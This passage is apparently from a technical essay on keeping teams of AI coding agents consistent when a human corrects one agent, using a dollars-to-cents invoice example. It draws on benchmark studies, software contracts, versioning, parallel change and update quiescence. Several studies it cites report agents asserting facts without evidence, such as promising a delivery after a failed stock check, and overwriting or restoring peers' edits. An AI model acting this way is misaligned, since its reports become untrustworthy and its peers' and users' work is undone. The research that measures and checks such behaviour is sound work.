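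In 70 of the pairs, the tasks are *complementary*: each request makes sense alone, but the two pieces have to fit together. In one pair, one agent has to make a security program recognise a certain network switch and write out a standard identifier for it, and the other has to read that identifier and look up the right software for the switch. The other 85 pairs are *contradictory*. Both agents have to change the same code, and the two reference solutions can't be merged mechanically, although a carefully written single version can satisfy both people. For instance, one person wants a stricter check on variable names, and the other wants the same check to accept names with dots in them. A and B are closer to a complementary pair, because they work in different files and disagree about what passes between them.

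Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 35 complementary and 50 contradictory pairs in several arrangements. When two agents worked at the same time, a program tried three ways of merging their patches and counted a success if any merge passed. The figures are percentages.

| Arrangement | Complementary | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86 | 62 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57 | 16 |
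| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 60 | 26 |
| Free messaging through a shared file | 63 | 20 |
| Synchronisation: messages at set checkpoints, through a shared file | 71 | 22 |
| Synchronisation with a separate inbox for each agent | 77 | 32 |
| Messaging, with each agent shown the other's request | 83 | 56 |
| Sequential hand-off: the second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 77 | 54 |

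With so few tasks, most of the differences between the messaging arrangements could be due to chance. Mediratta and colleagues also ran all 155 pairs with three open models in two harnesses. In those runs, free messaging raised the average from 58 to 66 per cent on complementary tasks and from 19 to 24 per cent on contradictory ones, compared with agents that only knew of each other. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. So messages help, at least where the two halves only have to fit together. With Opus 4.8, agents that exchanged messages also used roughly a fifth to a quarter more tokens than agents working without contact.

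In the message logs of Opus 4.8, most agents sent their first message before editing anything, but about a third of all messages were never read. Only 21 to 23 per cent were read before the recipient's first edit, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. The agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work.

A harness can fix part of this by delivering messages automatically. In Claude Code, for example, a message from another session reaches the model between tool calls. But CooperBench's harness also delivered messages automatically, and its pairs of agents still failed about three quarters of the time. CooperBench tested older models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that late reading is only one of the problems.

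The agents' messages were mostly sensible, but many agents failed to turn their agreements into working code. They discussed the code that connected their tasks in 76 per cent of the conversations about complementary tasks and 88 per cent of those about contradictory ones, and they reached a concrete agreement in 74 and 59 per cent respectively. Of the runs with an agreement on contradictory tasks, 61 per cent still ended in a merge conflict and only 19 per cent passed. Some agents had settled on a design and then both edited the same function to implement it, with differences as small as the style of quotation marks. On complementary tasks, 53 per cent of the failures merged cleanly but had two halves that differed on a name, an input or the form of the data. The mismatch between B's dollars and A's cents would be a failure of this kind.

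The sequential hand-off did far better than free messaging on contradictory tasks, and cost about the same as two agents working without contact. The second agent can read the finished code instead of relying on a description. In the invoice example, B would adapt its totals after A had finished the switch to cents. This takes longer, because B can't do that part of its work until A is done. Mediratta and colleagues point out that with many agents the waiting would soon become impractical.

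### What a log of the notice proves

The log often can't show A whether its notice worked. Yu and colleagues explain why, using the example of a purchasing agent whose order loses its approval. An entry that records the revocation doesn't show that the agent received it, and a record of receipt doesn't show that the agent used it. Even a request to cancel doesn't show that the order was still cancelled when the deadline came.

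They use the term *execution consistency* for agents doing what the task's rules require with the information they share, and they judge it one duty at a time. Each judgment can come out in three ways: no violation, violation or undetermined. To find a violation, an observer has to establish four things:

1. Something looks wrong, such as an order that went ahead on an old approval after the agent could see the new one.
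2. The rules gave a particular agent a duty to respond, and the deadline has passed.
3. The log covers every place where a response could have occurred, up to the deadline.
4. The log contains no valid response.

Clearing an agent requires less evidence, because one valid response in time is enough. If the log shows no cancellation but might have missed one, the result is undetermined. This happens when A can see its own message to B but not B's files.

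The deletion experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much depends on such evidence. It used 398 pairs of runs in which human judges found that one run had fulfilled its duty and the other had violated it. Across all the kinds of evidence they deleted, 328 pairs (82 per cent) became indistinguishable, and restoring the evidence made 321 of these distinguishable again.

Besides receipt and use, they deleted evidence of whether the agent that responded had the authority to do so, whether the rules still allowed an old version, and whether a repair lasted. In one pair, both runs record the same repair to a server's security settings, but in one, a later step undoes it. B could likewise switch to cents, truthfully tell A, and then bring the old code back by merging from an outdated copy. B's reply therefore proves little about the version that computes the customer's bill.

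The experiment shows that these kinds of evidence are necessary, but not how often real logs lack them. Yu and colleagues also had people examine 360 ordinary runs. These reviewers found a violation in 43 runs and none in 288, and could not decide on the other 29. In 29 of the 43 runs with a violation, an agent had assumed something without evidence, for example by promising a delivery after its stock check had failed. A third of the 360 logs came from a collection that contains only failed tasks, so the figures may not be typical.

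They also built a tool, CAVERT, that uses language models to extract this evidence from logs and then applies fixed rules. Its results matched the human judges' on 87.1 per cent of 720 runs, compared with 80.6 per cent for a language model given the same duties in its prompt. CAVERT can also block an action before it takes effect. In the purchasing example, it blocks an order that rests on the old approval and directs the agent to read the current one. On 180 tasks in a set of simulated apps with deliberately planted faults, agents succeeded 122 times with CAVERT and 89 times with a simpler checker that had the same power to block. When the researchers removed a lot of evidence, though, CAVERT wrongly reported no violation in 25 of 76 cases where the correct result was undetermined.

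A check like this could stop C's emails until B's totals reflect A's latest data, even if B overlooked the notice. Du and colleagues found a similar benefit from having software apply rules. When a new group of agents took over a team's rules, their code passed 34.6 per cent of the tests if they could only read the rules, and 41.2 per cent if software also applied them.

### What to write in the notice

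A could send B something like this:

> The human has told me to store money as whole cents. For a price of $19.99, the invoice field "amount" held 19.99 in version 1 of our contract and will hold 1999 in version 2. Your function that adds up the amounts reads this field. I will change the data and you will update your function, so please don't edit my files. I won't release version 2 until you send me the total your new code gives for 1999 and 500. It should be $24.99.

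Nobody has tested a notice like this as a whole, but each part of it responds to a failure in the experiments.

The notice gives the old and the new meaning in full because a complete description rescued 82 per cent of the runs in STALE. It can still be short, since in a simpler part of that study, with helpers written for the purpose, messages of about 130 tokens cut the average number of interfering failures from 2.50 to 0.04. The sample price matters because a more technical description could leave out what B needs. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the *signature* of a changed function, which lists its inputs and usually their types, for peers to check. But a signature would describe "amount" as a number both before and after the switch.

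The notice also names the field and the function that reads it. In CooperBench, the agents that avoided merge conflicts mentioned line numbers an average of 32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 for the others, and files 13.1 times, compared with 10.0. Being specific may not have caused the better results, because agents with a clearer plan probably find it easier to be specific. A more obvious benefit is that B doesn't have to work out which part of its code the notice is about.

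The sentence about who changes what may be the most useful. When Mediratta and colleagues showed each agent the other's request, the agents made one of them responsible for the disputed code in 85 per cent of their conversations about contradictory tasks. Runs with such an owner passed 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for runs without one. This too is a correlation, but it fits the failures in STALE where an agent edited a helper that its peer had already changed.

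A tells B that the change comes from the human because B might otherwise take it for a mistake. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents respected each other's work less when they could see the history of edits in Git, though they had expected the opposite. In hand-offs, the second agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines 30 per cent of the time with the history and 15 per cent without it. When the agents took several turns each, the share of runs in which one of them restored its own deleted lines rose from 15 per cent without the history to 39 per cent with it. Agents often read the other's edits as a failed attempt at their own task, and the history made it easy to bring back an older version. An agent that found 1999 in a field it knew as dollars could easily "repair" it in the same way. It's a reasonable guess that giving the reason prevents this, but the experiment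 didn't test it.

A should send the notice as soon as it has read the correction, before it edits anything. In CooperBench, 29.4 per cent of runs had a merge conflict when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. B may still read the notice late, so A holds version 2 back until it hears from B. The notice also includes the contract version, so B can tell which data the notice applies to even if it reads it an hour late.

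Finally, A asks for a total because a "yes" would show only that B had received the notice. An answer of $24.99 is evidence that B has acted on the notice and that the new code works on at least one example, though a single example could miss something like the delivery fee. Somebody also has to run the same test on the merged program before C sends any emails, in case the merge has restored B's old code.

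## How can an interface contract carry the change to those who rely on it?

A's notice to B covers one change. It doesn't reach agents that A forgot to notify or that join the project later, and B has to keep it in its context window while it works on the totals. An interface contract stays in one place where every agent can read it. The harness can also compare the contract with the code and look up who relies on a part that has changed. How much this helps in the dollars-and-cents case depends on what the agents wrote in the contract.

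### Demanding no more and promising no less

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains software contracts using the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or hasn't been paid for. In software, the caller's duties are the *precondition* of an operation, and the *postcondition* is what the operation guarantees in return. If a call doesn't meet the precondition, the mistake is in the caller's code. If the call meets it and the postcondition still fails, the mistake is in the supplier's code.

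In the invoice example, B requests an invoice from A's code. The precondition might be that the invoice exists, and the postcondition that "amount" holds its price in dollars. Meyer advises against having both sides check the same condition, because redundant checks complicate a program and add places for errors to occur. B can therefore assume that amounts are in dollars without testing each one. This is sensible as long as A keeps its promise, but it leaves B with no check of its own to detect an amount in cents.

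Meyer also covers code that takes over another piece of code's job, like a subcontractor. The new code may require less of the caller or guarantee more, but it may not require more or guarantee less, because the caller has only the original contract to go by. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* calls breaking this rule "dishonest subcontracting". The same rule applies to a new version of a contract, which is *compatible* with the old one if it requires no more of callers and guarantees no less.

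The switch to cents fails this test. For a price of $19.99, the old contract requires 19.99 and the new one requires 1999, and no value satisfies both. But if the contract specifies only that "amount" is a number, the switch would count as an improvement under the rule, because guaranteeing a whole number is slightly stronger than guaranteeing any number. The contract therefore has to include the unit, and preferably connect the field to something outside it, such as the price on the customer's order.

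A contract that includes the unit helps only if someone checks the data against it. The specification for one data file in NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter project required newton-seconds, but the software that produced the file used pound-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigation software therefore underestimated an effect on the spacecraft's path by a factor of 4.45, and NASA lost the spacecraft.

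Meyer adds that when programs run at the same time, a client can check that a queue has room and still find it full a moment later. B runs the same risk if it reads the unit and then the amount, so it should get both in a single read.

### What a version number can show

*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* uses version numbers to show whether a change is compatible. Each version has three numbers, such as 1.4.2. The supplier raises the first for an incompatible change, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a compatible bug fix. If the invoice contract is at version 1.0.0, a correction to A could move it to 2.0.0, 1.1.0 or 1.0.1, depending on how the correction changes the contract.

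| Correction to A | Effect on the contract | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rounding amounts to whole dollars, which A was doing by mistake | A keeps a promise it had been breaking | 1.0.1 |
| Supply a currency code, with every amount still in dollars | A promises more | 1.1.0 |
| Allow blank amounts in drafts | A promises less | 2.0.0 |
| Require a password for each request | A demands more | 2.0.0 |
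| Hold cents in "amount" | A replaces a promise | 2.0.0 |

B can then accept any version from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. It would get the currency code automatically and keep the old data when A releases the version with cents. A also can't put cents in version 1.0.0, because SemVer forbids changing a version after its release.

The protection depends on A choosing the right version number. A might consider a one-line edit a bug fix and release it as 1.0.1, which B would accept. Under SemVer, A should release another version that restores dollars as soon as it notices the mistake, but C may have sent emails by then. Version numbers starting with 0 offer no protection, because SemVer allows any change during early development. Under SemVer, an interface should move to 1.0.0 once users depend on it being stable. In a team of agents, that could be a few minutes into the job, when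 B starts writing its totals.

### Tests that B writes for A

A could judge the effect of a change better if it knew what its dependents use. LocationTech's *API Evolution* points out that a supplier with unknown users has to assume that somebody relies on every detail of the interface. In a small team, the dependents can tell A what they use.

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) gives the example of a shop's search service that sends each product's number, name, price, manufacturer and stock status. Two programs use the results, but neither uses the stock status, which the service gets through a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. The service's owners would like to drop the stock field, but both programs check each result against the full contract and would reject one without it.

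In Robinson's solution, each dependent writes tests that cover only what it uses, and the supplier can run them. The supplier can then drop the stock field without failing any test, but dropping the price fails both programs' tests and shows the supplier whom to talk to. The method works best inside one firm or another closed group, where the supplier can get its dependents to write such tests.

The tests in Robinson's example check only that a price is present, so they would pass with 1099 instead of 10.99. B needs to test that "amount" is 19.99 for a sample order of $19.99. If A runs this test after its edit, the test will fail. In the original story, A's tests passed because A had updated them along with the code. A shouldn't update B's test in the same way, since B is the one that knows what its code needs.

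As Robinson puts it, "a breaking change is still a breaking change". A learns from a failing test that it has a problem with B, but the test doesn't solve that problem.

### Keeping both fields for a while

A can often avoid the break by adding the new format before it removes the old one. This is called *parallel change*, or expand, migrate and contract ("contract" here means shrink). *Agile Technical Practices Distilled* (Santos, Consolaro and Di Gioia) credits the idea to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. Hodgson (2023) applies it to two programs that share a database. The program that writes the data starts by writing both the old and the new form, and drops the old one only when every part of the system supports the new one.

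For an invoice of $19.99, the steps would be as follows:

| Step | A supplies | B reads | B supplies | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | amount: 19.99 | amount | total: 19.99 | total |
| A expands | amount: 19.99, amountCents: 1999 | amount | total: 19.99 | total |
| B migrates | both fields | amountCents | total: 19.99, totalCents: 1999 | total |
| C migrates | both fields | amountCents | both totals | totalCents |
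| A and B contract | amountCents: 1999 | amountCents | totalCents: 1999 | totalCents |

At every step, the field each agent reads is in the unit it expects, so the customer gets the right bill. Unlike with two-phase commit, the agents don't have to switch at the same moment. If B is in the middle of a long test run, it can migrate an hour later. C relies on B's total, so B has to either go through the same steps with that total or keep supplying it in dollars, in which case C doesn't have to change.

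Under SemVer, A releases both fields as version 1.1.0, with "amount" marked as deprecated, and removes "amount" in version 2.0.0. Until then, A should calculate "amount" from "amountCents" instead of storing both, because a later edit could change one and miss the other. This also fits the human's instruction, since A now stores money only as whole cents.

The last step, removing the old field, is easy to forget because nothing fails if the field stays. A may have finished its run by the time C has migrated, so someone has to take responsibility for the removal. Thoughtworks (2021), a software consultancy, recommended the method for interfaces between programs but had rarely seen it used there.

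### When the old field can't stay

Some corrections rule out keeping the old behaviour, even temporarily. Suppose the invoice data includes customers' full card numbers, and the human tells A to supply only the last four digits. If A keeps the old field until every dependent has migrated, the full numbers stay visible and A hasn't carried out the correction. Parallel change is also impossible if A can no longer produce the old value, for example because the payment company has taken over the amounts.

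A then has to break its dependents' code, but it can choose how. *Silent BC Breaking Changes* (ezyang, 2026), a blog post by a developer of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, discusses a function that returned the sum from one machine when users would expect the sum from all of them. If the developers just corrected the function, anyone who relied on the partial sum would get a different number without an error. The post recommends first making the function fail with a message that gives two replacements, one for the partial sum and one for the full sum. Once everyone has chosen, the developers can bring the function back with its new behaviour.

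The same method works if the human insists that "amount" itself must hold cents. A first replaces "amount" with "amountDollars" and "amountCents". B's code stops with an error, B switches to one of the two, and A later brings "amount" back in cents. The customer's bill may be late, but it won't be for $1,999.00. If A's data is just a file, it can't produce an error message when B reads it, so B's code has to treat a missing amount as an error, not as zero.

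For interfaces with many users, ezyang suggests a warning before the error, and a switch that temporarily restores the old behaviour for anyone who isn't ready. Both are reasonable for a change of currency unit. For the card numbers, A should skip the warning, and nobody should be able to restore the old behaviour.

### A harness that tracks who relies on what

So far, the agents have had to remember to update the contract, run one another's tests and look up who still reads the old field. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves some of this work to the harness. Its leader agent divides a programming job into modules and gives each module to one worker. The workers communicate only through structured records, including a contract for each module, and can't send one another messages.

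The contract comes into play at several points:

1. The worker that owns a module declares the names of its functions and classes, how to call them and what they return.
2. The harness generates *stubs*, which are placeholder modules with the declared names but no working code. Other workers can already write code that imports them. Calling an unfinished function produces an error.
3. Each worker registers the names it relies on.
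4. When the owner submits its module, the harness checks the code against the contract without running it. It rejects the module only if it can prove a mismatch, such as a missing function or a different list of inputs. If it can't decide, it leaves the question to the workers' tests.
5. If the owner changes the contract, the harness compares the two versions, notifies the workers registered for any changed or removed name, and marks them as stale. A stale worker can't complete its task until it has read the current contract and registered again.

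The last rule addresses the risk that an agent may read a plain notice too late or never. Under AECP, B couldn't finish until it had read the new contract. But the rule applies only to registered workers that haven't finished. C is registered for B's totals but not for A's amounts, so it would hear of a change only if B revised its own contract.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole program from a written description. They used five models, with three workers per team. The score is the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

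| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.471 |
| Team with free messages | about 0.41 |
| AECP team | 0.521 |

AECP's score was 28.2 per cent higher than that of the team with free messages, and its teams finished in 16.5 per cent less time. The two teams had the same plan, the same division of work and a shared workspace, so the gain comes from the way they communicated. Part of it makes up for a poor starting point, since the team with free messages did worse than a single agent. Compared with that single agent, AECP's score was 10.6 per cent higher, and it used 46 per cent more tokens. (Without a message channel, a compromised worker also couldn't relay malicious instructions as messages.)

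In tests of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the 104 tasks of one benchmark, contract revisions triggered notices to dependent workers in 62 per cent of the tasks. No human changed an instruction during these runs, so the workers revised the contracts on their own. A team would therefore often use a rule that sends these notices, even if human corrections were rare. In 54 per cent of the tasks, the static check found at least one module that broke its contract.

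The contracts also reduced token use. Xue and colleagues' initial team, in which workers were isolated and a manager merged their code, used 12.31 million tokens per task. Sharing a workspace and recorded findings reduced this to 9.17 million, and adding contracts reduced it by another 13.2 per cent, to 7.96 million. However, a team that used free messages needed fewer tokens on the same benchmark, 7.37 million.

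None of these experiments tested the revision rule alone, because the researchers added it together with the rest of the contract: the declarations, the stubs and the static check. Most of the saving could come from the stubs, for example, because workers that agree on names from the start have less code to rewrite later.

The static check would also miss the switch to cents, because it compares names, inputs and types, and a contract lists a shared record's fields but not their values. If A puts 1999 in "amount", every declared name is still there. A also has no reason to revise the contract, so the harness doesn't mark B as stale. With parallel change, A has to declare a new field, "amountCents", and later remove "amount". The harness can detect both changes, so putting the unit in the field's name makes the rest of AECP more useful.

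A could also record the change as a finding, a short text that the harness attaches to a file and shows to any worker that opens it. A finding can come with a small program that tests it, but AECP lets these programs check only the code's structure, so they couldn't confirm the unit.

AECP leaves it to B to adapt to the new contract after reading it, so B could register again and still submit its old code. Xue and colleagues don't report how often workers did this, but a language model judged that they used 36 per cent of the findings the harness showed them. Some of the other findings were probably irrelevant to the work at hand, so the unused 64 per cent isn't a failure rate.

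### Checking the work again instead of reading the contract again

A stricter rule would require B to show that its code still works under the new contract. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical proofs about C programs. It assigns each function an agent, which writes the function's precondition and postcondition. A separate program, Frama-C/WP, then tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

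To prove something about its own function, an agent has to know what the functions it calls will do. If their agents haven't published contracts yet, it assumes some and carries on, much as B builds on A's promise before A's code exists. Two kinds of event then bring the contracts into line:

- A *Supply* event occurs when an agent publishes a new version of its contract. The agents of all functions that call this one check the affected proofs again. If the proofs still hold, they have nothing more to do.
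- A *Demand* event goes the other way. An agent that can't complete its proof asks the agent of a function it calls to promise more or require less.

For instance, a main program may need a function to reverse a list, while the function's contract guarantees nothing about the result. The main program's agent can demand the missing guarantee. The function's agent then tries to prove it, and may have to strengthen the function's precondition or demand something from the functions it calls. One request can therefore lead to changes several levels away, in both callers and callees.

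The method worked on a program of about 20,000 lines that reads security certificates. VERDICT with Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 339 minutes to prove all the conditions that rule out crashes and similar errors. The best earlier tool in the comparison proved 58.3 per cent of them in 4,209 minutes. Experts had previously needed months to verify this program by hand.

Unlike AECP's revision rule, the Demand events were tested separately. When Lin and colleagues removed them, the share of contract conditions that VERDICT could prove fell from 99.7 per cent to between 81 and 84 per cent on two programs where functions call one another through 8 or 10 levels. The share hardly changed on programs with at most four levels. The researchers didn't remove the Supply events, because an agent could then keep relying on a proof that a new contract had made invalid.

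Long chains also made reconciliation slow. With 32 agents working on the 10-level program, VERDICT would have been 19 times as fast as a single agent if it had stopped after the first round of proofs. The later rounds, in which agents replaced their assumptions with real contracts, reduced the speedup to 7 times. The invoice team's chain has only two links, so it should need few such rounds.

A proof could expose the error with the cents if the contracts included the right conditions. Suppose B has promised that its total equals the sum of the order's prices in dollars. Once A's contract defines "amount" as 100 times the price, B's proof fails, because its code now gives 100 times the right total. VERDICT mainly checks for errors such as division by zero or invalid use of memory, not wrong totals such as a bill for $1,999.00, so B would have to add the condition about dollars itself.

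The contracts in VERDICT also describe code that stays the same, so granting a Demand usually means proving something that was already true of the function. But if B asks A to keep supplying dollars, A has to write code to do it, which the human's correction may not allow. A can grant the request if the human only wants money stored as cents, but not if the human wants "amount" itself to change today.

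## When should peers be paused?

If "amount" itself has to hold cents today, every line B writes before the two agents settle the new format may need rewriting, so A can ask B to stop until then. The pause keeps B from building more on a promise that A is about to withdraw, but it doesn't fix the code B has already written.

Even a justified pause delays work. B sits idle, C soon runs out of totals, and if the coordinator stops the whole team to be safe, D's login page is late for no reason. A pause can also block the change it should protect. Suppose A tells B to stop all work, then waits for B to report the total its new code gives for 1999 and 500. B can't write the new code during the pause, and A won't release the new data without the total, so neither can continue, which is called a *deadlock*. To avoid it, B has to stay free to do whatever the switch requires.

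### Who has to stop before A can switch

Engineers faced this problem when they wanted to replace part of a running system without shutting down the rest. In *A model for change management* (1988), Kramer and Magee looked for rules that would leave the changed system consistent and disturb it as little as possible. Their later paper, *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990), uses a condition called *quiescence*.

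A transaction here is a piece of work that one component starts and others may help finish. A component is *passive* if it has no unfinished transactions of its own and starts no new ones, though it still answers requests from others. It is *quiescent* if, in addition, it isn't answering any request and no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it. Engineers can safely replace a quiescent component. To make a component quiescent, they have to make it passive, along with every component whose transactions could reach it, directly or through others.

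Suppose the invoice software is already running. C starts a transaction for each bill by requesting the total from B, and B requests the amounts from A.

| Agent | Connection to A | What it does before A switches |
|---|---|---|
| A | Supplies the amounts | Starts nothing new, but answers requests for bills in progress |
| B | Asks A for amounts | Starts nothing new, but answers C |
| C | Asks B for totals, so its requests reach A | Finishes the bills it has begun and starts no more |
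| D | None | Keeps working |

B has to keep answering C because freezing B would cause another deadlock. C would wait for a total that never came, and A would wait for C to finish its bill.

The rule depends on which requests are possible, whether or not anybody makes them. If D's login page can look up a customer's address in A's data, D must become passive too, even if nobody logs in all afternoon. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, by Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, therefore describes quiescence as safe but potentially very disruptive.

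Quiescence can also take a long time to reach. *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs* (Hayden, Saur and colleagues) cites other researchers' warning that waiting for every part of a program to reach a safe point could delay an update indefinitely. *From Global to Local Quiescence* (Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues) says that stopping all the parts at once reduces the quality of service and can be extremely hard to program. The wait would probably be longer with agents. If B is still writing its code, its "transaction" is the whole job of writing and testing a function, which may take many minutes, whereas a program usually answers a request in a fraction of a second.

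### Switching in the middle of a job

Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called *tranquillity*. It lets engineers replace a component during a transaction, as long as the transaction won't use the component again or hasn't used it yet. If B has already read the amounts for a bill and only has to add them up, A can switch without waiting for B to finish.

Tranquillity gives up some safety because it covers only the requests that a transaction makes directly. In an example from Baresi and colleagues, a website's portal gets a security token from a login service and passes it to another component, which asks the login service to verify it. The login service is tranquil between these two requests because the portal has finished with it and the other component hasn't contacted it yet. But if engineers install a new encryption method at that moment, the service will reject the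 token it issued.

The same could happen with a bill. Suppose C asks A for the item prices to print on the bill, then asks B for the total. If A switches to cents between the two requests, B gets its amounts in cents. The bill could then list a single item at 19.99 and a total of 1999.

Vandewoude and colleagues assumed that such indirect requests don't depend on the transaction that led to them, so the requests can use any version. Baresi and colleagues object that this is often false and that engineers may find it hard to check. They propose *version consistency*, which means that a transaction and everything it sets off may use the old version of a component or the new one, but never both. A could switch before C's first request for a bill or after B's last one, so each bill would be entirely in dollars or entirely in cents.

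This gives the same guarantee as quiescence with less waiting, but it requires information about what each running transaction may still need. In ordinary software, a tool can determine much of this from the code. A language-model agent decides what to read next as it works, so the harness may be unable to determine whether B will need A's data again.

Baresi and colleagues also prove that no program can always determine whether an update is safe at a given moment, even if the component is idle. In their example, one function calls another twice and feeds the first answer into the second call. The old version of the called function always returns 0. The new version returns 1 if it receives 2, returns 0 if it receives 1, and otherwise runs some other program before returning 0.

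Either version gives a final answer of 0 when it starts with 2. But if the update comes between the two calls, the old version returns 0 and the new version takes that 0 as input, so the other program runs. The update is then safe only if that program eventually stops, and no method can determine this for every program. Any practical rule will therefore sometimes make agents wait when they didn't need to.

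### When continuing costs less

Whether B should stop depends on how likely it is that B's work will turn out to be invalid. Suppose A and the human need 10 minutes to settle the change. If B pauses, it loses those 10 minutes. If B continues and its work is still valid, it loses nothing. If the work is invalid, B loses the 10 minutes and needs another *r* minutes to remove or repair what it wrote. With *p* as the chance that the work is invalid, the average cost of continuing is

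*p* × (10 + *r*).

If the repair takes 5 minutes, continuing loses less time on average than pausing when 15*p* is less than 10, which means *p* is below two thirds. Invalid work might also lead to an outside effect, such as a wrong bill, that the firm considers as bad as losing 100 minutes. The expected loss from continuing is then equivalent to 115*p* minutes, so continuing is better only if *p* is below about 0.09.

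The limit moves with the circumstances. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Continuing is cheaper if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes to settle, 5 to repair | 0.67 |
| The same, with a further loss of 100 from an outside effect | 0.09 |
| 10 minutes to settle, 5 to repair, but B can do 8 minutes of other useful work during a pause | 0.13 |
| 30 minutes to settle, 5 to repair | 0.86 |

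The third row suggests that a coordinator should look for other work for its agents before pausing any of them. If B can write the part of its code that prints customers' names, pausing its work on the totals wastes very little time. A long pause looks unattractive in the last row, but that result depends on the repair staying at 5 minutes however much B builds. If the repair grows in proportion to the wait, to 15 minutes here, the limit returns to two thirds.

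For the switch to cents, *p* is close to 1 for B's totals, so B should stop working on them even if no email is about to go out. For D it is close to 0. If the human only asks A to add a currency code, B's existing code is probably still usable, and B can carry on while A finds out whether any invoices are in euros.

C's emails are the reason to pause at a low *p*, but the harness may be able to prevent them without stopping C's work. If it revokes C's permission to publish and lets C keep preparing drafts, the loss of 100 disappears and the limit for C returns to two thirds.

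The comparison counts only time. A paused agent uses no tokens, while an agent that continues uses them even if its work is later discarded. A firm that worries more about its token bill than about a 10-minute delay would pause B at a lower *p*.

### What interruption does to people

The timing of the interruption may also matter, though most of the evidence on this comes from people. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) compared four ways of choosing the moment, and *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes the same experiment more fully.

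Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. Each character had to bounce three times in three places. From time to time, the players also had to match coloured shapes, a task that hid the game while it kept running. Each round lasted four and a half minutes, with 59 jumpers and 80 matching tasks. Everyone played 24 rounds, half of them for practice, including some with only one of the two tasks.

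The matching tasks interrupted the game in four ways:

- *Immediate*: each task appeared as soon as it was due.
- *Negotiated*: a brief flash announced the task, and the player decided when to do it.
- *Mediated*: a program counted the jumpers on the screen and held tasks back while there were many, though it let tasks through if too many were waiting.
- *Scheduled*: the waiting tasks appeared every 25 seconds.

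No method was best for everything. Where the table names two methods, the experiment didn't separate them.

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Few switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Few matching errors | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Leaving few matching tasks undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Doing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |

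Players who could choose when to handle an interruption did well at the game but put off the matching tasks, and the delay didn't come from taking more care over the answers. Seventeen of the 36 players preferred this method, while five ranked it last. McFarlane recommends it unless small delays in handling the interruption are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better.

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) tested how much a few seconds' difference in the timing of an interruption matters. They had previously measured people's pupils during computer tasks to find when mental effort was high or low. They then had 12 people plan routes, edit documents and sort emails, and interrupted them with a news article that needed a title. An experimenter watched each person's screen and sent the article at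 a low-effort boundary between steps, at a high-effort boundary, or at a random time.

In the editing task, the good moment came after the last edit, before the person opened the menu to save. The bad moment came when the person had placed the cursor but hadn't typed the change. People took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume their task after an interruption at a good moment, 6.69 seconds after one at a bad moment, and 5.66 seconds after one at a random moment. They also found interruptions at good moments less annoying, although that difference could be due to chance.

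Larger breaks in a task are better still. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) distinguish three sizes. For a programmer, a fine break comes between editing code and testing it, a medium one between two files of the same project, and a coarse one between the project and something else, such as choosing music. Their earlier experiments had found that interruptions were less disruptive at larger breaks. The Oasis system detects breaks from a person's computer activity and holds notifications until one occurs. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that this kind of delay reduced frustration and reaction time compared with immediate delivery, although the software had trouble distinguishing break sizes.

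### What carries over to agents

Annoyance and preference matter when A asks the human a question, but they don't help decide when the human should interrupt A. The seconds people need to resume a task don't apply to agents either. Iqbal and Bailey attribute that delay to mental effort, which is lower at a boundary because people have less to keep in mind. But if the harness stores B's conversation and files, B can wait an hour and resume from exactly the same text.

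That means an agent loses little by pausing, but the correction that comes with the pause still changes the text B works from. Agents can also lose track of unfinished steps. McFarlane describes an airline crew that interrupted its pre-takeoff checks to talk to air traffic control and never returned to the checks. The plane took off with its flaps in the wrong position and crashed. A could similarly start writing its notice to B, receive a second correction, and never send the notice. A harness that stores A's list of unfinished steps outside the conversation can show A the list again when A resumes.

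Boundaries between steps could still be good moments to pause agents, because of the state of their files rather than their attention. In the middle of an edit, B's files may not run. After B has finished and tested a function, there is a working version to save, which gives the later comparison between dollars and cents a clear starting point.

The conflict between finishing the current job and answering promptly probably carries over to agents too. Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents left about a third of their messages unread, much as McFarlane's players put off their matching tasks. Zeng and colleagues' coding agents did slightly better when all results arrived together at the end, but a correction can't wait that long, because by then B will have built its totals on dollars. Neither experiment compared human corrections made at good and bad moments in an agent's work, so the case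 for boundaries rests on the state of the files.

### Stopping now or after the current command

The human who corrects A can either stop it at once or wait for its current tool call to end. Stopping the model while it writes is usually harmless, since the harness can discard the unfinished text, but interrupting a command may cause harm.

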